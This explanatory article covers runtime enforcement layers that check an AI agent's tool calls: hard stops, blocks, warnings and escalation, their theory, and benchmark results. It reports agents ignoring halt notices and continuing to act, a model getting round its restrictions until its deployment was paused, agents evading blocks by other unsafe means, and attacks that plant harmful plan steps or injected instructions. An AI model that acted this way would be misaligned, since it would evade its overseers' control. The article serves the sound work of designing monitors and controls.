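# Runtime enforcement of rules on AI agents: stopping, blocking and warning, and their side effects

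## How a runtime check works and what it can do about a violation

Runtime enforcement checks each action an AI agent proposes against a set of rules before the action takes place, and intervenes if the action would break one. An AI agent here is a large language model running in a loop. It requests an action through a software tool (such as a database search, a payment or a file deletion), receives the result, and decides what to request next. Because tools change things outside the model, an agent's mistake can lose money or data well before anyone reads its final answer.

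Developers usually put their rules into the agent's instructions first, but the model can break them. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shop's refund policy in its instructions. The model still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account that the customer named, although the customer had paid by credit card. A checking layer outside the model does not depend on the model following its instructions.

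Many of the concepts now used in runtime checks on agents come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science older than language models that studies how a monitor can judge a running program from what the program has done so far. Research on agents themselves is newer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, classes ten of them as work on enforcement, and counts the handling of violations among the less studied parts of the field. Every deployment still has to choose how to handle them. A layer that has caught a forbidden payment can shut the agent down, refuse the payment and let the agent carry on, warn the agent, or call in a person, and the choice greatly affects the rest of the run.

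### The agent loop and the place of the check

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for writing and enforcing rules about agents, describes the loop in terms of a model, a set of tools, an environment in which the tools run, and a context window (the text the model can see). At step i, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and proposes a tool call with a tool name nᵢ and arguments aᵢ. The environment runs the call and returns a result rᵢ, which joins the context before the model's next step. The record of one step is cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i), and the trace is the ordered list of these records.

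An agent writes a tool call as text. The call has no effect on the world until an ordinary program reads the text, recognises the request and passes it to the tool. Before the tool runs, the enforcement layer adds the proposed call to the end of the trace so far and tests the extended trace against its rules (called constraints).

Some constraints can be checked from the call alone. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, gives the example of a small script that reads each proposed shell command and returns "deny" if it contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. Constraints on the sequence of calls also require the trace. For example, a customer-service agent may look up customers by e-mail address and fetch order details, but it must identify the customer first. Kamath and colleagues describe a test in which an agent fetched and disclosed an order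 without doing so. A filter that checked only the call fetching the order would not have caught this. Their system, Agent-C, also queries the state behind the tools, because the trace does not always contain the necessary information. For example, checking whether a refund goes to the original payment method requires the shop's records, which the agent may never have opened.

The layer's position limits it in two ways. First, it checks a call before there is a result, so a rule about results cannot prevent the call that produces them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, offers a separate check that runs after the tool and can replace its output with a rejection message, but by then the tool has already run. Second, the layer can check only the calls that pass through it. In the same kit, the checks apply to functions that the developer defines. OpenAI notes that they do not apply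 to its built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches to files.

### Which constraints a layer can enforce during a run

The term "runtime monitoring" often covers both detecting a violation and responding to it, but these are separate jobs. Dantas and colleagues distinguish systems that observe and report a violation from those that observe and intervene. They also distinguish checks made before the run, on a complete plan; during the run, on each action just before it executes; and after the run, on the finished trace. A check during the run can handle agents that plan as they go, but it cannot judge actions the agent has not yet proposed, which limits which constraints it can enforce.

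Take the rule "never upload a file before scanning it". If the agent uploads first, no later step can repair the order, since a scan that comes afterwards does not come before. The beginning of the trace has already settled the matter. Runtime verification has a name for such a beginning. As *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the definition by Kupferman and Vardi, a bad prefix of a property is a prefix that no continuation can turn into a trace with that property. Elkoussy and Perez carry the notion over to agents and count a constraint κ as enforceable when it has a bad prefix:

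∃ p ∀ e : p · e ⊭ κ

In words, there is some beginning p such that, whatever continuation e follows it, the joined trace violates κ.

The rule "every opened file is eventually closed" has no bad prefixes, because an agent that has left a file open for forty steps may still close it at the forty-first. The layer is therefore never justified in stepping in. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the general distinction that every trace violating a safety property has a bad prefix, while a liveness property has no bad prefixes. "Never upload before scanning" is a safety property, and the rule about files is a liveness property.

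A monitor can confirm some liveness properties during a run. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) uses the example "eventually s is reached", which a monitor can confirm as soon as s occurs but can never refute. A monitor can't even confirm the rule about files, because an agent that has closed every file can open another. Once the run ends, however, the rule is either true or false of the trace, so AgentLTL leaves such constraints out of the live check and scores them afterwards.

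A requirement that something eventually happen can sometimes be rewritten as a safety property, which the layer can enforce. One way is to add a deadline. "Scan within five steps of the download" is violated once five steps pass without a scan. Another way is to treat the end of the run as an event that the layer can refuse. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that also sits between an agent and its environment, can require the agent to meet certain obligations before it declares itself done. "Do not finish while a file is open" is a safety property, and the layer can enforce it by blocking the finishing call. This only works for runs that end with such a call. If the agent exhausts its budget of calls, or the layer ends the run because of another rule, the file stays open.

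AgentLTL's definition is also more permissive than it looks, since it requires only one bad prefix. If the two rules above are joined into one ("scan before uploading, and close every opened file"), the combined rule counts as enforceable because uploading before scanning is a bad prefix. But leaving a file open also violates the combined rule, and the layer will not catch that before the end. It is therefore better to write the two rules as separate constraints.

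### The enforcement algorithm

The procedure that Elkoussy and Perez give for the live check is short. Restated in plain pseudo-code:

```
enforce(call, trace):
    candidate = trace followed by call
    for each constraint in the enforceable set:
        if candidate definitively violates the constraint:
            return the response for that constraint's severity
    return ALLOW
```

The "if" line detects a violation, and the line below it responds. Each constraint has its own severity, so the same layer can end the run over a forbidden payment but only log an untidy search.

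*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) states that a monitor may report a violation only when it can deduce from the trace so far that every possible continuation violates the property. Without this condition, a check can block correct behavior. For example, AgentLTL's predicate Before(scan, upload) is true when the first scan precedes the first upload and false when either call is missing from the trace. If an agent correctly proposes the scan first, the candidate trace contains a scan but no upload, so the predicate is false and a layer that simply evaluated it would refuse the scan.

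The loop in the pseudo-code returns at the first broken constraint it finds. If a call breaks a log-only rule near the top of the list and a run-ending rule further down, the layer logs the first breach and lets the call through. A designer who mixes severities therefore needs to test the strictest constraints first. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so the layer must leave a refused call out of the trace it tests next. Otherwise, it would flag every later call. Once a violating call has run, the constraint stays broken for the rest of the run. The pseudo-code doesn't specify what the layer should do then, but the sensible course is to report the breach once and stop testing that constraint.

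### The responses

AgentLTL defines four severity levels, the strictest of which is the hard stop. The layer does not run the offending call, records an error for that step, and ends the whole run immediately, so the agent has no turn in which to react. Elkoussy and Perez include this level for completeness and did not use it as a separate setting in their experiments.

A soft-block also prevents the offending call from running, but the agent receives an error message instead of a result and may correct itself. The layer counts blocked attempts and, after a set number, switches to a hard stop. In the experiments, the limit was three violations of the same constraint.

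Like the soft-block, block-and-warn withholds the call and sends a warning, but it never ends the run and it lets the agent override the block. If the agent's next call is byte-identical to the refused one, with the same tool name and arguments, the layer treats the repetition as a deliberate override and runs the call. If the next call differs but still violates the constraint, the layer blocks it and warns again, and after that only a repetition of this newer call counts as an override.

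The mildest level, which AgentLTL labels TOLERATE, is log-only. The call runs, and the layer writes the violation into a log.

AgentLTL does not offer a plain block, which is a refusal that the agent can neither override nor use up by retrying, but commercial tools do. In OpenAI's kit, a check that runs before a tool can allow the call, reject it with a message, or raise a "tripwire" error. Rejecting the call is a plain block, while raising the error is a hard stop because it immediately halts the program that drives the agent.

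Escalation gives the decision to a person instead of the software or the agent. OpenAI's documentation uses the example of a tool that cancels customers' orders. The model can still decide that a cancellation is needed, but the run pauses until a human approves or rejects it. A run can pause this way whenever the agent calls a particular tool, or when a constraint is violated. Elkoussy and Perez say that some uses will require escalation and rolling back what earlier calls have done, but they tested neither.

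Some checks block a call and also help the agent correct it. *MENTOR* returns advice with each blocked call, naming a call that has to come first or supplying repaired arguments. Agent-C, from Kamath and colleagues, can intervene while the model is still writing. When it finds that a partial or finished call would violate a constraint, it makes the model generate again, with a penalty on the text that led to the violation, until the call complies or the retries run out. With open-weight models, it can back up and change a single argument. This requires token probabilities, which commercial providers do not expose, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

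Products and papers use the same terms differently, so readers should check what each one means. "Soft" is the most misleading. In AgentLTL, soft-block can end a run, and block-and-warn is the only setting that never does, so a reader who assumes that "soft enforcement" only logs violations will badly misread the results. A warning in AgentLTL accompanies a refusal, whereas "Warning" in *Configure Execution Guardrails*, a help page from the software vendor Optimizely, marks a run that deviated moderately from its usual pattern but that the product still lets finish. "Blocking" can also refer to timing, as when OpenAI uses "blocking execution" for a check that finishes before the agent starts, as opposed to one that runs alongside it.

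### An example: scan, then upload

Suppose a company tells an agent to scan `report.pdf` for malware and then upload it to a folder named `client`. The layer enforces one constraint, that a file must be scanned before it is uploaded. The agent's first call is the upload. The trace was empty, so the candidate trace contains only an upload, with no scan before it, which is a bad prefix.

In log-only mode, the upload goes through and the violation is logged. The agent may well scan the report in its second call and announce in its third that the job is complete, but if the scan finds an infection, the infected report is already in the client's folder. A hard stop ends the run before the upload, so the report never reaches the folder, but it has not been scanned and somebody has to find the error record and start again.

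The three refusing responses (block, soft-block and block-and-warn) lead to the same sequence of calls if the agent acts on the refusal message. It scans the file at call 2 and uploads it at call 3, which the layer now permits because the trace contains a scan. At call 4 it reports that it has finished. Escalation leads to the same sequence if the person rejects the first upload and the layer passes the refusal on to the agent. If the person approves the first upload, the file goes out unscanned, as it would under log-only, but with a person's approval.

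The responses have different effects when the agent keeps trying after a refusal. For example, an agent might react to the first refusal by trying a different folder, then repeat that second attempt exactly, and only then try scanning.

| Response | Call 1: upload to `client` | Call 2: upload to `archive` | Call 3: exact repeat of call 2 | Call 4: scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Layer refuses | Layer refuses | Layer refuses | Scan runs; a permitted upload can follow |
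| Soft-block, limit of three | Layer refuses (first violation) | Layer refuses (second) | Layer refuses (third) and ends the run | The agent never gets this far |
| Block-and-warn | Layer refuses and warns | Layer refuses and warns again | Upload runs, unscanned | Scan runs, too late |
| Escalation, with a person who always rejects | Layer holds the call; person rejects | Layer holds the call; person rejects | Layer holds the call; person rejects | Scan runs; a permitted upload can follow |

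Call 2 shows why the exact wording of the override rule matters. If the agent had repeated its first upload, block-and-warn would have let it through. Changing the folder made it a new call, and the layer refused it because it still broke the constraint. Going back to the `client` folder at call 3 would not have worked either, because the layer would have compared that call with the attempt on `archive`. Similarly, an agent that lists a directory after the first refusal and then repeats its upload gets another warning, because the repeat was not the very next call.

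It is less certain how closely a repeated call must match the first to count as "identical". Elkoussy and Perez specify a byte-for-byte match when they define the response, but in their statistics on insistence they refer to repeats with equivalent arguments, which is a looser test. Under the strict definition, if an agent repeats its upload with the same two arguments in a different order, the layer treats it as a new call and refuses it.

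## The case for ending the run

A rule violation is often a symptom of another problem. The agent may have misread the task, or it may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Blocking the action leaves that problem in place, and the agent may then do something harmful that the rules don't cover, since the people who wrote them could list only the bad actions they thought of. Suppose a fraudster has talked a shop's refund agent into paying him. The enforcement layer blocks the refund to his PayPal account, but the agent then e-mails him a gift voucher, which no rule forbids. Ending the run at the first violation would have prevented the voucher too.

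A rule violation is evidence that the agent's later calls may also break rules, and ending the run prevents those calls. This works however persistent or confused the model is, because a program outside the model ends the loop.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused the entire internal deployment of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had got round its restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

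### What a halting monitor can enforce

The theory of hard stops is older than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and can intervene only by terminating it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections belong to this class, as does an enforcement layer that stops the run at every violation.

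Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it. The policy must be a test p on single runs, because the monitor sees only the run in front of it. A beginning τ that fails the test must stay failed however the run continues, because the program might end at exactly that point:

¬p(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬p(τσ)

And every unacceptable run σ must fail after some finite number of steps i:

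¬p(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬p(σ[..i])

Here τσ is the beginning τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's test is stricter than AgentLTL's, so the combined rule about scanning and closing files passes AgentLTL's test but fails Schneider's.

Access control meets the conditions because every forbidden run contains a moment when someone attempts a forbidden operation. Schneider's example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file also meets them. The monitor for that rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" at the first read. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor terminates it.

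Some familiar security goals fall outside the class:

- Preventing leaks of information is not a test on single runs. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and one run does not contain that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as the ban on sending after reading, but it then also stops harmless messages.
- A monitor can keep a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the delivery happen. A seller that simply halts after taking the money complies with the rule.
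- "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource" is a safety property, yet a monitor cannot enforce it, because time goes on after the program stops. With a limit of ten execution steps the rule becomes enforceable, since a stopped program takes no steps.

The second case matters for agents because a hard stop can itself cause it. If an agent takes a customer's payment and then breaks an unrelated rule, ending the run can leave the customer having paid for nothing.

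Schneider argued that a monitor sometimes needs to terminate a program, rather than report the error and let the program try a different step, because some policies leave no acceptable step to try. Suppose the rule is "scan within five calls of the download" and the scanner is offline when the fifth call comes up. Every call the agent could make then breaks the rule, and a layer that could only refuse calls would have to refuse every call from then on. A monitor that must always notify the program and let it continue can therefore enforce fewer policies than one that may halt it.

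Schneider left open whether policies of this kind matter in practice, and he also showed that a monitor loses nothing by having both options. His result therefore supports keeping a halt in reserve, as a soft-block does, more than it supports halting at the first violation. A monitor that can also suppress single actions or insert its own can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

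The guarantee also assumes that the program cannot tamper with the monitor and that the monitor has enough control to stop the program. If an agent has shell access, the monitor's code and rules must be kept out of every folder the agent can write to. Common agent software does not always give the monitor enough control to stop a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that in some frameworks a tool call can still take effect after the operator has cancelled the run.

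### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

Writing "stop when told to" into an agent's instructions would be simpler than building a layer that ends the run. Munirathinam (2026) compared the two approaches in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* The trials used a halt notice, a fixed line of text that software can recognise, followed by a plain-English request to issue no further commands and return control to the operator.

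Munirathinam tested six models from four vendors on a mock task with tools. Each model had 20 trials in which surrounding software ended the loop as soon as the notice appeared in a tool's result, 20 in which the agent had to decide for itself how to respond to the notice, and 10 without a notice. The software stopped the agent in all 120 enforced trials, with no tool actions afterwards, and never stopped it in the 60 trials without a notice. When the agents decided for themselves, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%) and took 195 further actions in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 stops, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 trials.

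Munirathinam calls the 120 out of 120 result an engineering validation rather than a behavioural finding, because it follows from how the software works. The program reads each tool result before the model gets another turn and ends the run if it recognises the notice, so the model makes no decision to measure. The trials could only have uncovered a fault in the program, for instance with a model that requests several tools at once, and they uncovered none.

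The figure of 28 out of 120 describes behaviour, and an earlier experiment in the same paper gives some idea of the reasons for it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were checking the disk space, memory and load of a real server when they were told to halt. They carried on in all 40 runs. In 20 of those runs the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents' final reports did not mention it. In the other 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same server, stopped in 16 of 20 runs. The tasks were short and only read data, and Munirathinam acknowledges that an agent with two commands left may have been finishing up rather than defying the request. Newer models may also respond differently. But an operator who enforces the stop does not have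 to test each model separately, as one who relied on the request would.

Munirathinam's trials compare a hard stop with a request to the model. The designer of an enforcement layer has to choose between a hard stop and a plain block, neither of which needs the model's cooperation. A hard stop also protects against later calls that no constraint covers, but the trials do not compare it with a block. Munirathinam notes that a malicious server could send the notice to manipulate an agent. If software enforced the notice, this would work every time, so anyone able to write into a tool's output could end the run.

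### Tying a safety flag to a halt

Some agents check their own plans, but nothing acts on the result. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, calls this the enforcement gap. The agents in the study write a plan, review it with the same model, and revise it. The review can raise a safety flag, but by default the program that runs the loop only logs the flag and continues. Wang attributes this to designers adding the review to improve the quality of the work, not as a security measure.

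Wang tested enforcement by planting a harmful step in the agent's plan and putting it back after every revision. With the same reviewing model and planted goal, the only change was whether the program logged flags (enforcement off) or aborted the run at any flag (enforcement on). In a pooled set of about 200 runs per setting, covering commercial and open-weight models, attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs with enforcement off and 10.8% with it on. In a separate set with five commercial models, the rates fell from 26–58% to 0–2%.

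Wang explains the drop with a simple formula. If p_d is the probability that the review flags an attack and p_e the probability that the program halts when it does, then

attack success rate ≥ 1 − p_d · p_e

When p_e is zero, the right-hand side is 1 for any value of p_d, so better detection gains nothing. The reasoning is sound on that point, but the formula fits the data badly. Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71, which gives a minimum attack success rate of 29% with enforcement on, but the measured rate was 10.8%. Wang counts this as confirmation, although it contradicts the bound. The formula treats every attack the program fails to halt as a success, but only 48.3% of attacks succeeded even with enforcement off. Multiplying that rate by the 29% that escape detection gives 14%, which is much closer to the measured rate, and repeated rounds of review would lower it further.

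Wang traces the remaining 10.8% to runs with open-weight models whose flags never triggered a halt. This can happen because the reviewer misses the planted step or because the program cannot read the reviewer's verdict. In a separate test of ten open-weight models as reviewers, the models let through between 16% and 99% of the harmful steps that were hardest to notice, and the largest model did worst. Commercial models also produce verdicts that the program cannot read. On AgentDojo, an independent benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, enforcement only reduced attack success against xAI's Grok-4 from 76.8% to 47.3%. The model hedged its reviews, and the program found no flag to act on in 87% of the runs with enforcement on.

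The headline figure needs some care because Wang records every halted run as a failed attack, whatever its plan contained. A program that halted every run would therefore score 0%. The attacker is also unusually powerful, since it can write directly into the agent's plan. When Wang delivered the harmful instruction through a tool's output, as an outside attacker would more likely have to, the attack succeeded in two of about 110 runs with enforcement off (1.8%) and one of about 110 with it on (0.9%). Wang also found that ten rounds of review and revision never produced a clean plan in 217 runs. But the experiment itself put the harmful step back each time, so this result isn't a good reason to stop a compromised run instead of letting it continue.

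Wang claims that the gap exists in all five agent frameworks tested. For two of them, AutoGen and LangChain, Wang read the source code of one version of each and found no built-in setting that lets a critic's safety verdict stop a run. Wang then wrote loops that imitate the frameworks' default behaviour and attacked those. Halting the run when the critic raised a flag cut attack success from 74% to 24% in the imitation of AutoGen and from 83% to 31% in the imitation of LangChain. The source code supports the narrow claim that developers using those versions had to write the stop themselves. The attack rates were measured on Wang's imitations with Wang's prompts, and applications built with the frameworks may behave quite differently. Khan notes that AutoGen is now in maintenance and has a successor. Wang's wider statement that no deployed framework has such a stop is hard to reconcile with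 OpenAI's Agents SDK, which has a tripwire that ends the run.

### False alarms

The main objection to a hard stop is that it ends the run whether the alarm is real or false, so the user loses the unfinished work and any chance that the agent would have recovered. Wang tested enforcement on harmless tasks and found that it wrongly halted 4 of 250 runs, or 1.6%. The plans in all four runs contained cautious wording, such as a step to check the user's permission before proceeding, which the reviewing model flagged as a sign of danger.

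Most runs in ordinary use are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can make most stops mistaken. If one run in a thousand is under attack, 100,000 runs contain 100 attacks. At Wang's rate of 1.6%, a check that caught all 100 would also end about 1,600 harmless runs, so around 94% of its stops would be mistakes. A violation flagged by such a check is much weaker evidence that a run has gone wrong than a violation of a precise rule that harmless runs almost never break.

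Long runs make the problem worse when the layer tests every call. If each harmless call has a probability f of setting off a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a run of n calls ends early with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each call independently has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance that a false alarm ends a 50-call run is about 40%. A layer that only refuses calls would be just as likely to raise a false alarm, but the agent could continue afterwards.

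Error rates measured elsewhere may not apply to a particular agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for planted instructions, found that false alarm rates on ordinary prose do not predict those on the structured data that tools return. It recommends measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs and calculating how many tasks they would block.

Ending runs can make an agent much less useful. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison on AgentDojo in which a rule-based enforcer called AgentSpec cut successful attacks to zero. But it blocked so many harmless runs that usefulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were only 0.40 with a Llama model and 0.10 with a Mistral model. The paper's own monitor halted runs for this comparison, but in deployment it sends the agent a reminder instead.

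The monitor OpenAI introduced after its pause is also milder than a hard stop. It suspends the session and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

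## The case for refusing the call and letting the agent continue

When one call in a run breaks a rule, the rest of the run is often sound. By the time a shop's agent proposes a refund to the wrong account, it may have identified the customer, found the order and worked out the right amount. A plain block withholds the refund and keeps that work. It can also return a reason, such as "refunds must go to the original payment method", so the agent can try again with the customer's card. A hard stop prevents the forbidden payment just as well, but somebody has to restart the job before the customer gets any money.

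A false alarm also does less damage when it blocks a single call than when it ends the whole run, provided the agent has another permitted way to reach the goal.

Blocking a call does not prevent later harmful calls that no rule covers, and this remains the main argument for a hard stop. Blocking therefore makes most sense if violations are mostly isolated errors that the agent can correct.

### Monitors that can suppress an action

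Schneider's monitors could only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, studied monitors with more options. They model a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program wants to take and outputs the actions that actually take effect. There are four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only end the program, much like Schneider's monitors.
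- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can end the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things.

In these terms, a hard stop is truncation and a plain block is suppression. Suppose a program tries to perform the sequence upload, scan, upload, and the rule is to scan before uploading. A truncation automaton ends the program at the first action and outputs nothing. A suppression automaton drops the first upload and outputs scan, upload, which obeys the rule and still completes an upload. An insertion automaton could add a scan before the first upload. That works only if the monitor has everything the extra action needs, and Ligatti and colleagues point out that it may lack data such as passwords or secret keys.

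They require a useful monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. A false block is therefore a failure of transparency. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that discards every action never outputs a violation.

Whether suppression lets a monitor enforce more rules depends on whether the monitor can hold back an action while it considers later ones. Ligatti and colleagues' strictest definition, precise enforcement, requires the monitor to pass on each action of a valid run before considering the next. They recommend this standard for interactive programs that need an action to return a value before continuing, and an agent that calls tools is such a program.

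If a rule is not a safety property, some beginning of a run, τ, breaks it but a continuation σ repairs it. The monitor has to let τ through because the full run may be τσ, which is valid. If the program instead stops after τ, the monitor has allowed a violation. So if the program can take actions in any order, a monitor held to this standard can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions.

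An edit automaton can enforce more rules if it may hold actions back and release them later. For instance, it could hold back a payment until the program has ordered the delivery, and then release both. But an agent that needs the payment confirmed before it orders the delivery would be stuck.

For most agents, the advantage of a block over a hard stop comes from what the agent does after the refusal. The theory of edit automata doesn't cover this, because it treats the program's attempted actions as a fixed sequence. An agent can read the refusal and choose a different next call, so whether it then finishes the task is an empirical question.

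### Tools that carry out forbidden changes without an error

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested blocks in a setting where violations would otherwise go unnoticed. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes bookings through tools. A cancellation tool of the kind they describe checks that the reservation exists, then marks it as cancelled without checking whether the fare, timing or insurance allows it.

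Reddy and colleagues call a tool policy-permissive when the policy is written only in the document the model has to follow. A self-enforcing tool checks each change against the rule and returns an error instead of making a forbidden one.

When a policy-permissive tool carries out a forbidden cancellation, it returns no error, the agent tells the customer that everything is done, and the database is wrong. Such silent errors made up 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Running the agent again is a poor remedy because nothing in the record shows which runs need repeating. Blocking the call makes the error visible while the agent can still act on it.

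The experiment placed four checks in front of the tools that write to the database. Each check is a small function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The layer can read the database but not change it, and it calls no language model. It runs four checks in order. The first rejects cancellations that the policy forbids because of fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown. The second rejects baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy. The third rejects any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth rejects a write to any record that the agent has not read in the current session. As soon as one check rejects a write, the layer blocks it and gives the agent a structured reason in place of the tool's result.

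### Results on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 tasks five times with the checks and five times without. Another OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, played the customer. They used the benchmark's evaluator, which replays the agent's recorded calls in a fresh copy of the environment and scores the final state. That copy has no checks, so the replay could have carried out writes that the layer had blocked. To prevent this, they first removed the refused calls from the record.

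| Agent | Successful runs without checks | Successful runs with checks | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication used 15 new random seeds per task, and the gain was almost identical, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But Reddy and colleagues evaluated the checks on the same 50 tasks throughout, so the replication doesn't show that they would work as well on other tasks. The result for gpt-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, is less certain because nobody has replicated it and its interval nearly reaches zero.

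The checks also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. It solved 8.0% of the tasks in all five attempts without them and 26.0% with them. This would matter to an airline, whose agent gets one attempt per customer.

In one task relevant to the argument that a manipulated agent should be stopped, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the checks, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1 handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and without them in at most one of 16. The cancellation check reads the facts from the database, so the lie doesn't affect it. Blocking the call was enough here, even though the agent had believed the lie, because a rule covered the cancellation the customer wanted.

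### How much of the gain came from refusals

A check can change a run only if it fires, so Reddy and colleagues split the 50 tasks by whether any check fired in the gpt-4o-mini runs. In the 26 tasks where one did, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 19.2 points (interval 6.9 to 33.1). In the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a gain of 5.0 points with an interval that includes zero (−5.0 to 14.2).

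Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

About 10 of the 12.4 points come from tasks in which the layer refused something. The other 2.4 come from tasks with no refusals, so refusals can't have caused them, and they could be due to chance. For gpt-5.2, the gain also came from tasks in which checks fired. Success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% in those 18 tasks and fell by 2.5 points in the other 32.

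The calculation also shows why a gain measured in one deployment may not carry over to another. On eight tasks chosen for their many violations of this kind, the same checks raised gpt-4o-mini's success by 30.0 points. An operator whose agent rarely attempts a forbidden write would probably see a much smaller gain.

Even with the checks, gpt-4o-mini failed 87 of its 130 runs on the tasks where a check fired. In one task it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times.

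Dantas and colleagues describe a much worse result from a study on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The enforcement layer in that study stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings under 5% of tasks ended with a correct result and no unsafe action, because the agents got round the blocks by other unsafe means. The finding comes from a single study, and the survey calls for independent replication.

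### A second test with different rules

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) also tested blocking on τ²-bench's airline tasks. They had the agent's own model translate the policy document into 16 rules instead of writing the rules by hand. They then ran each of the 50 tasks twice with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model.

Success rose from 39% to 54%, and the interval for the gain was 4 to 26 points. The agent made 26 writes that broke a rule without the layer and none with it. Zhang and colleagues ran the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions through the rules, and none was refused.

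With the layer, the share of runs with at least one incorrect write fell from 54% to 35%. The remaining incorrect writes broke no rule. Some were the right kind of call with the wrong arguments, and others were changes the task did not require.

With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the layer made no clear difference. Success was 73.0% without it and 75.5% with it, and the interval for the gain included zero. Without the layer, this model attempted a forbidden write in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. That fits the calculation above, since a block can help only in runs where the agent attempts something forbidden.

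Zhang and colleagues also tried two weaker interventions with Qwen3-235B. In one, the layer showed the agent the relevant facts from the database and which rules already applied, but blocked nothing. Success was 52%. In the other, the layer refused a forbidden write once but let the agent override the refusal, and success was 49%. The success rates for these two interventions and the plain block are within one another's margins of error, so much of the gain in completed tasks may come from the information rather than the block. The number of forbidden writes that went through differed more. It was four when the agent only saw the facts, eight when it could override the refusal, and zero under the plain block. On this evidence, the strongest reason to choose a plain block is to prevent forbidden changes that would themselves do damage.

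The experiment with the hand-written checks has the same ambiguity. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons given in the refusals may account for part of the recovery, and they did not compare these refusals with generic ones. They also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. More forceful wording probably would not have helped against the lying customer, because in that case the agent was wrong about the facts, not the rule.

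Neither study included a condition in which a violation ended the run, so the gains don't measure how much better blocking a call is than stopping the run. They don't directly measure recovery either. In 24 of the 50 tasks, as Zhang and colleagues ran them, the correct outcome was an unchanged database. In such a task, refusing a forbidden cancellation can be enough to keep the database correct, even if the agent achieves nothing afterwards.

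### What happens when the check is wrong

Reddy and colleagues audited their checks against the benchmark's reference solutions, counting a refusal as correct if the reference solution also avoided the refused write. The audit pooled several sets of runs and included a fifth check, on changes to the cheapest "basic economy" fares, which they left out of the final four. They also measured how success changed when they removed one check from the set of five.

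| Check | Precision (share of refusals that were correct) | False blocks | All refusals | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 100% | 0 | 161 | −2 |
| Passenger count | 100% | 0 | 9 | +4 |
| Basic economy | 83% | 3 | 18 | +6 |
| Read before write | 78% | 20 | 90 | +3 |
| Baggage | 5% | 40 | 42 | +3 |

The five checks together were right in 257 of 320 refusals, or 80%, but one of them, the baggage check, was nearly always wrong. An operator who looked only at the total would probably keep the baggage check.

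The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered success, and Reddy and colleagues credit it with almost all of the gain. Success rose by four points without the passenger check, even though all its refusals were correct. Differences of this size could easily be noise, because the interval around the main result spans about 17 points.

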